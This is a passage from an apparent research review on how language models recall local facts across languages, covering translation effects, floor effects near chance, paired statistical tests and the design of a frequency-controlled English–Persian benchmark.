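Some evidence suggests that the English versions lost information. GPT-5.5 did better in the original languages even on universal questions, averaged over 91 languages that include Tangale and Jju, two small languages of Nigeria. The model is unlikely to understand these languages better than English, so imperfect translation is a more plausible reason, although it may also have seen some of the exam papers during training. Having people translate a sample of both kinds of question would show how much of the 6.4 points comes from translation. In *MultiLoKo*, human translations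 didn't remove the benefit of the original language, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower on machine translations than on human ones.

### How reliable are the labels?

GPT-5.5 also labeled which facts were well documented in English, without counting documents. It may have labeled a fact obscure partly because the question's English translation was unclear. Such questions would then tend to fall into the region-embedded group and lower that group's English score.

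Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions using the English versions. They agreed with each other on 76% of the questions and with GPT-5.5 on an average of 79.5%. Deciding whether a question is local at all seems easier. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 500 questions in five languages. GPT-5.2 matched the majority label on 90.6% of them, and it mislabelled universal questions as local more often than local questions as universal.

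Comparing texts is a more direct way to find facts that are poorly documented in a larger language. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) uses facts that appear in the opening sections of Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedia articles but are missing from the Mandarin and German versions. Models consistently failed to answer questions about these facts from memory. This method covers only Wikipedia, but it doesn't rely on a model to classify facts as obscure.

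Places that share a language provide another comparison, since a model's skill in the language should be about the same for both. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, models scored on average 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions about Hong Kong. Hong Kong may be better documented in English. However, the two sets of questions come from different exams, and Hong Kong uses traditional characters, so the language isn't quite the same either.

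### When scores are close to zero

A model that knows few local facts has few correct answers to lose when the language changes. This alone can look like a local-language advantage. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, provide a clear example. Native speakers of four languages of Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The team asked them about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. These are the averages for eight models in two of the languages:

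| Facts about | English | Yorùbá | Drop in points | Share of English score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 23.6 | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 21.7 | 56% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 8.9 | 56% |

Subtracting the drops suggests that Yorùbá has an advantage of almost 14 points on Nigerian facts. The advantage is about 0.3 in log-odds, and there is hardly any when the drops are measured as a proportion of the English scores. If the models misunderstand 45% of Yorùbá questions, whatever the topic, all three scores should fall by 45%, which is close to what happened. The table therefore gives little reason to think that Yorùbá helps models recall facts about Nigeria.

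The same calculation is possible for *INCLUDE-2.0*, after a correction for guessing among its four options:

| Model | Share of English score kept, region-agnostic | Share kept, region-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 105% | 124% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 102% | 117% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 43% |

The advantage remains for the three larger models but disappears for Llama 3.1 8B. Measured in percentage points, this small model had seemed to have the largest advantage in the table, at 10.4. Its region-embedded scores were 29.5% and 35.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

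Log-odds solve this problem only if the formula allows for guessing, and the one in *The Masked Advantage* doesn't. That formula would give Llama 3.1 8B an advantage of about 0.39 on these scores. Zhang and colleagues dropped models that scored below 35% on any set of questions, which should limit the distortion but not remove it. The distortion can't explain cases where a model does better on local questions in the local language than in English, as was typical in Chinese and French.

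In *NaijaFacts*, missing knowledge matters more than language. Even in English, the models scored about 30 points lower on facts about Nigeria than on facts about the other two countries, while switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on Nigerian facts by 9 points. Letting the models answer non-English questions in English changed the averages by less than 2 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models don't know the facts. The test suggests that writing the answer in Yorùbá was not the obstacle, but the models still had to understand a Yorùbá question. Some facts may also be stored but hard to recall in any language.

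Nigeria is very unlikely to be rare in English text. In English, the team's best model answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture across all 54 African countries, but only 26% on statistics. A country can appear often in the training corpus while few documents give its fertility rate for a particular year, so the relevant measure here is how often the fact appears. The results are less precise than 100 questions would suggest, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

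*NaijaFacts* tests the newest models of any of these studies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Both answered 28% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English. In Yorùbá, Claude Opus 5 answered 24% correctly and GPT-5.6 answered 22%. Differences this small could be due to chance. None of the studies covers GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Right in only one language

*INCLUDE-2.0* also sorts each pair of answers into one of four outcomes. For all questions except the region-agnostic ones, the results for three models were:

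| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 65.2% | 61.3% | 40.9% |
| Right in the original language only | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| Right in English only | 4.4% | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| Wrong in both | 18.8% | 20.5% | 31.1% |

This pattern holds for most of the models tested. All four commercial models did better on these questions in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Of the 20 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, 18 did better in English, by up to 11 points. The commercial models' better language skill probably explains much of this difference, since they lose little or nothing when universal questions are asked in the original language.

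Many of the answers that are right in only one language could be lucky guesses. If Llama 3.1 70B knew exactly the same facts in both languages and guessed independently on the other questions, then at its overall accuracy it would still get about 11% of the questions right only in English and another 11% only in the original language. The actual figures are 15.3% and 12.7%. For GPT-5.5, guessing would produce just under 7% each way, so it can't explain why the model is right only in the original language (11.6%) so much more often than only in English (4.4%).

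Guessing also complicates the subtraction used in *INCLUDE-2.0*. The paper takes the questions a model answers correctly in English and calculates the share the model gets wrong in the original language. It then subtracts the share for universal questions from the share for regional questions. The largest difference was 5.8 points, for Qwen 3 32B (32.7% against 26.9%), which *INCLUDE-2.0* interprets as a small extra difficulty with regional facts in the original language.

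But Qwen 3 32B knows fewer of the regional facts, so more of its correct English answers to these questions must be lucky guesses, and it will seldom guess the same answer correctly in another language. If its guesses were independent across languages, they alone would produce a difference of about 9 points. The 5.8-point difference is therefore not evidence that regional facts are harder to recall in the local language. This measure makes the local language look worse on hard questions, while subtracting percentage points makes it look better.

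"Knowledge-dark" questions, which the 23 models get wrong in both languages, are the most likely to reveal missing knowledge. They made up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions overall, but 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Most of the 23 models were open-weight, so a stronger model might still answer some of these questions.

For about half of such questions from Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than chance. Models that only lacked the knowledge would guess and get about 25% right. A score well below that means many models chose the same wrong option. They may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. Having local experts check these questions would show how many are really cases of missing knowledge.

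### Matching the question to the person

A crossed design, which asks about facts local to each language in every language, can do without universal questions. Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked 12 open models about 2,079 deceased public figures, 231 for each of nine languages. They matched the groups by the number of Wikipedia editions with an article on each person. They asked each question in all nine languages, covering dates and places of birth, citizenship and occupation.

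Iferroudjene and colleagues conclude that asking about people in their own language doesn't reliably help. For example, when asked for places of birth, models scored best in a language other than the group's own for eight of the nine groups. They scored worst in Arabic regardless of whom the question was about, and they often answered questions about Arabic-speaking people much better in English or German.

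This is useful advice for someone choosing a language for a question, but the comparison can't detect an advantage that the language effect hides. Arabic could help with Arabic-speaking people and still be the worst language for asking about them. To find such an advantage, one would compare each score with what the group of people and the language of the question would lead us to expect:

matching effect = score − average for these people − average for this language + overall average

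A matching effect would be part of the variation that neither the people nor the question's language explains. This unexplained variation was 3.5% of the total for occupations and 27% for dates of birth, but the study doesn't test how much of it comes from matching.

Italian gave the best scores for place of birth in every model and for every group of people, probably because of how the question was worded. The other prompts ask for a city or town, but the Italian one asks for the *paese*, which can mean either "town" or "country". An answer that gets only the country right earns 80% of the credit, so the Italian question may have been easier.

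Choosing people with the same number of Wikipedia editions also doesn't make them equally common in each language. An Arabic poet and a German politician may both have articles in 15 languages, but the poet's name probably appears more often in Arabic text. A matching effect could reflect this difference in frequency. Researchers could test this by counting the names in each language's training corpus and checking whether the effect grows with the difference.

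## How should a new test be built and its scores read?

To test the frequency explanation, researchers have to count how often each language's training text mentions an entity, so they need a model with a public training corpus. In a test comparing English and Persian, a search for a name written in Persian won't pick up English text because the two languages use different scripts.

### Which model and corpus?

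The training text is public for both OLMo and Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. OLMo is the weaker choice here because *Dolma* (2024) describes the corpus behind its early versions as English. The training data of the newer OLMo 3.1 is also public, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page, but a team would have to measure how much of it is Persian before using it.

The Apertus model suits the test better. *Apertus* lists 1,811 languages and reports that about 41% of the text available for the first stage of training was non-English. Nearly all the non-English text came from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages.

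The version matters, because later stages used different mixtures of text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 4 trillion further tokens of text, images and sound, including new collections of PDFs and translations. Counts made for the first version don't include this data. The simplest model to test is the 8-billion-parameter one saved at the end of its first stage, if the developers released that version. It was trained on 7 trillion tokens from a pool of 8.6 trillion, so one set of counts from that pool covers all the text that could have been used to train it. It will answer less well than the finished model, which the team could test next.

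The team should count entity mentions in the developers' filtered text, not in the original FineWeb-2. The developers removed websites that had opted out, which cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. For nine languages, they also removed the 5% of documents rated most toxic. They published the code for these steps.

### Counting the names

A team that knows in advance which names to count can use a program to find thousands of them in a single pass through the text, without a search engine. Search tools are still useful for finding spellings of the names and for reading the passages that were counted.

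In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) made 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training text searchable, including all the first-stage data, and published their code. Their system can find documents that contain both a subject and an answer, and the number of these documents gives the fact frequency. But it ignores capital letters, so a search for "Turkey" also returns documents about the bird. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index with an extra field for exact forms. About 68% of the documents in the main European part of the data were copies, but Altemir Mariñas and colleagues stored identical documents only once. The model trained on the copies, so a count should include them.

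Other tools are better for preparation than for the final count:

- Infini-gram mini, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, put online with a free search page, counts exact strings in any script. It covers two mainly English collections and three web crawls from 2025, not Apertus's corpus. It also finds strings inside longer words, such as "Iran" in "Iranian".
- SoftMatcha 2 finds similar wordings, but similarity is a poor guide to identity. In an example from Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, a search for "olympics gold medalist" rated "olympics silver medalist" as a closer match than "olympic gold medallist". The tool also can't connect "U.S." with "United States".
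- OlmoTrace, a feature that Ai2 (2025) offers for OLMo, shows training documents that share phrases with an answer. When the software developer Simon Willison asked OLMo about himself, none of the documents it showed were about him. A shared phrase doesn't identify where a model learned a fact.

The count has to include every common form of a name. An article may introduce Pablo Picasso by his full name and then call him Picasso, so a search for the full name misses most of the mentions. Persian also has spelling variants, and for their Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji and colleagues listed five forms of "physics" alone.

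Searching for short forms of a name also finds other people with the same surname. For each name, someone should read perhaps 50 of the passages found. If 40 are about the right entity, the team can multiply the count by 0.8. It can drop names that are mostly ambiguous.

### Four groups of entities

The team sorts the entities by their two counts:

- frequent in both languages, such as Albert Einstein;
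- frequent in English only, such as many American baseball players;
- frequent in Persian only, such as many Iranian television presenters;
- rare in both, such as a small village in Portugal.

These examples are guesses until someone counts how often each name appears in the training text. "Frequent" could mean more than 100,000 mentions and "rare" fewer than 1,000, with names in between left out. Oji and colleagues found clear transfer from English above 100,000 mentions and almost none below 1,000. The same limits should apply in both languages, even though the Persian corpus is much smaller, because transfer probably depends on how many times a name appears, not on its share of the text.

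An entity's frequency group can change with the corpus. The Persian-related subjects in that experiment had a median of 284 English mentions in 187 billion tokens. Apertus's first-stage pool has about 26 times as much English text. At the same rate, a subject with 284 mentions would have more than 7,000 in that pool and would no longer count as rare.

The groups also need the same mix of question types. If one group asked mostly about capitals and another mostly about places of death, a difference in difficulty between the two types would look like an effect of frequency. In the Persian experiment, models did well on capitals in English but little better than guessing on places of death.

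The explanations predict different results for the four groups:

| What decides the answer | Frequent in both | Frequent in English only | Frequent in Persian only | Rare in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the question's language | Right in both | Right in English only | Right in Persian only | Wrong in both |
| The larger of the two counts, because transfer is good | Right in both | Right in both | Right in both | Wrong in both |
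| Frequency in either language, but only English knowledge transfers | Right in both | Right in both | Right in Persian only | Wrong in both |
| Language skill | English ahead | English ahead by the same amount | English ahead by the same amount | English ahead by the same amount |

Real results will probably reflect both language and frequency. Suppose the English score is 15 points higher for entities frequent in both languages or in neither, 35 points higher for those frequent only in English, and 5 points lower for those frequent only in Persian. The average gap of 15 points would suggest a language effect, and the 40-point difference between the English-only and Persian-only groups would suggest that frequency also matters. If the model knows very few facts about the entities that are rare in both languages, the gap for that group will shrink whatever its cause, because the model will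 answer few of those questions correctly in either language.

Each question appears in both languages, so an easy fact raises both scores and has little effect on the gap between them. This is the main advantage over comparing famous entities with obscure ones in a single language.

### Writing the questions

Question writers should work from the fact triple, not from an English sentence. An English speaker writes the English question and a Persian speaker writes the Persian one, so both questions test the same fact but neither is a translation. A second speaker of each language checks the questions and accepted answers without seeing the model's results. Each question should use the spelling of the name that is most common in that language's corpus, because otherwise the model could fail on an unusual spelling of a common name.

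Several wordings of each question are better than one. Oji and colleagues used five wordings per relation, and the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across them was as high as 5.2 points. That is larger than many of the gaps researchers try to explain.

The test should include everyday properties as well as named facts, since almost all the evidence on frequency concerns names. For example, two questions could be whether a player plucks or strikes the strings of a banjo, and the same for a santur, an Iranian instrument played with small hammers. The banjo is presumably much more common in English text and the santur in Persian. The team can count how often such things are named but not how often their properties are stated, so it should report results on property questions separately.

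Multiple-choice questions need wrong options that are hard to rule out and about as common in the corpus as the right answer. Most entities that are frequent only in Persian will be Iranian, so with easier options, a model that tends to choose Iranian answers in Persian would seem to confirm the frequency explanation. For a question about which instrument a musician plays, Oji and colleagues suggest using instruments that the musician's bandmates play as the wrong options, after excluding any that the musician is also known to play.

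Even hard distractors can reveal the right answer. A model that Oji and colleagues trained only on Persian text scored 32.8% on the English questions, while guessing among five options would score 20%. Some of that gap may come from English words and names on Persian web pages. A direct check is to replace the subject's name with "this person" or "this city". If the model still scores above chance, the options contain clues.

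The model should answer each question about ten times in each language, and only its most common answer should count. This reduces the chance that a single unlucky answer looks like a language-dependent error. The team should set this rule, the frequency limits and the accepted answers before testing the model.

### Does the model understand the question and the name?

Two controls help separate missing knowledge from other failures. In the first, the model reads a short Persian passage about an invented person and then answers the usual kind of question about that person. It can't rely on memory, so a wrong answer means it has trouble with the question form or with writing the answer. The second control repeats the task in English, which shows how much of the trouble is specific to Persian.

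The second control tests whether the model can match the Persian name to the English one. The model chooses the English name from several similar names, then answers the original Persian question twice more, once with the English name added in brackets and once with an unrelated English word in the brackets. If only the English name helps, the model probably had the fact but failed to connect it with the Persian name.

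The main result should include questions whose names the model fails to recognize, because rarity may cause errors partly by making names harder to recognize. A second result should cover only the questions with recognized names.

### Comparing paired answers

Suppose the model answers 600 questions in both languages, 150 from each group, with these results:

| | Right in Persian | Wrong in Persian |
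|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong in English | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy is 60.0% in English and 56.7% in Persian. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 100 questions that the model got right in just one language. If the language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The difference between the two sides would then have a standard deviation of √100, or 10:

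z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 20/10 = 2.0

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. This result is borderline, since 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven about 5.7% of the time. The 95% interval for the accuracy gap runs from about 0.1 to 6.6 points.

An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions, would give a z of only about 1.2. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes variation in question difficulty.

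The evidence becomes much weaker when the team splits the questions by frequency. The table gives two ways in which the same 100 questions could be distributed, with those right only in English first:

| Group | No effect of frequency | Strong effect of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent in both | 15 to 10 | 15 to 10 |
| Frequent in English only | 15 to 10 | 20 to 5 |
| Frequent in Persian only | 15 to 10 | 10 to 15 |
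| Rare in both | 15 to 10 | 15 to 10 |
| Total | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |

If frequency has no effect, z is 5/√25 = 1.0 in every group. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 42% of the time. To bring z back to 2.0 in each group, the team would need four times as many questions, or 2,400 in total.

The frequency explanation doesn't require a significant gap in every group, though. It predicts a difference between the two middle groups. In the right-hand column, English accounts for 20 of the 25 one-sided results (80%) in one group and 10 of the 25 (40%) in the other. The two groups together average 60%, so

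z = (0.80 − 0.40) / √(0.60 · 0.40 · (1/25 + 1/25)) = 2.9

This is fairly strong evidence, even though the total is 60 to 40 in both columns. If a study published only the total, readers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### How many questions are enough?

A test planned to reach exactly z = 2.0 would miss a real effect of the expected size about half the time. The next table gives the approximate numbers for an 80% chance of a significant result, if one question in six is right in only one language, as above:

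| Result to detect | Questions right in only one language, per group | All questions, per group |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-to-40 split within one group | 194 | 1,160 |
| 70% against 50% in the two middle groups | 93 | 560 |
| 80% against 40% in the two middle groups | 23 | 140 |

About 150 questions per group are therefore enough to detect a strong effect of frequency but not a moderate one. A sensible plan would be 560 questions in each of the two middle groups and 150 in each of the other two, or 1,420 in all. A multiple-choice test may need more, because lucky guesses fall about equally on both sides of the comparison and dilute the effect. A separate conclusion about everyday properties would require another set of questions of the same size.

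Finding the entities may be the hardest part. When Oji and colleagues used a language model to propose Persian-related facts, it kept producing ones about the same few subjects, and a Persian speaker had to do much of the selection of the final 114 facts by hand.

The team can't make up for this by repeating questions or by writing several about one person. Ten answers to one question make that result more reliable but still concern a single fact. Five questions about the same poet aren't independent, because a model that fails to recognize the poet's name may get all five wrong.

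### Reading a published gap without corpus counts

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can sort entities into the four groups by their true counts, but a reader can still learn something from a published gap by checking a few points.

- **How many questions were right in only one language?** Suppose a model scores 70% in English and 65% in Persian on 400 questions. If every question it gets right in Persian is also right in English, the split is 20 to 0 and z is 4.5. But the split could also be as close as 140 to 120, in which case z is only 1.2.
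- **Do the questions and scoring hold up?** A reader who knows the language can look at 20 or 30 of the answers marked wrong. If several turn out to be correct or the questions are faulty, the size of the gap means little.
- **Is there a similar gap on questions that need no local knowledge?** If so, weak language skill is the likelier cause.
- **How did the study estimate frequency?** Counts from a public corpus in the question's language are a better substitute than Wikipedia page views or the number of Wikipedia editions with an article.
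- **Where is the gap largest?** The frequency explanation predicts a larger gap for names that are rare in the question's language but common in English than for names common in both. If the study published its questions, a reader can look up the names in a public web crawl and check.
- **Did the model have help?** A chatbot that searches the web may not be using its stored knowledge at all. A model that reasons in English before answering may avoid a retrieval failure that would appear if it answered directly.
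- **Does "doesn't know" mean wrong in every language?** A study that asked in only one language can't show a knowledge gap.
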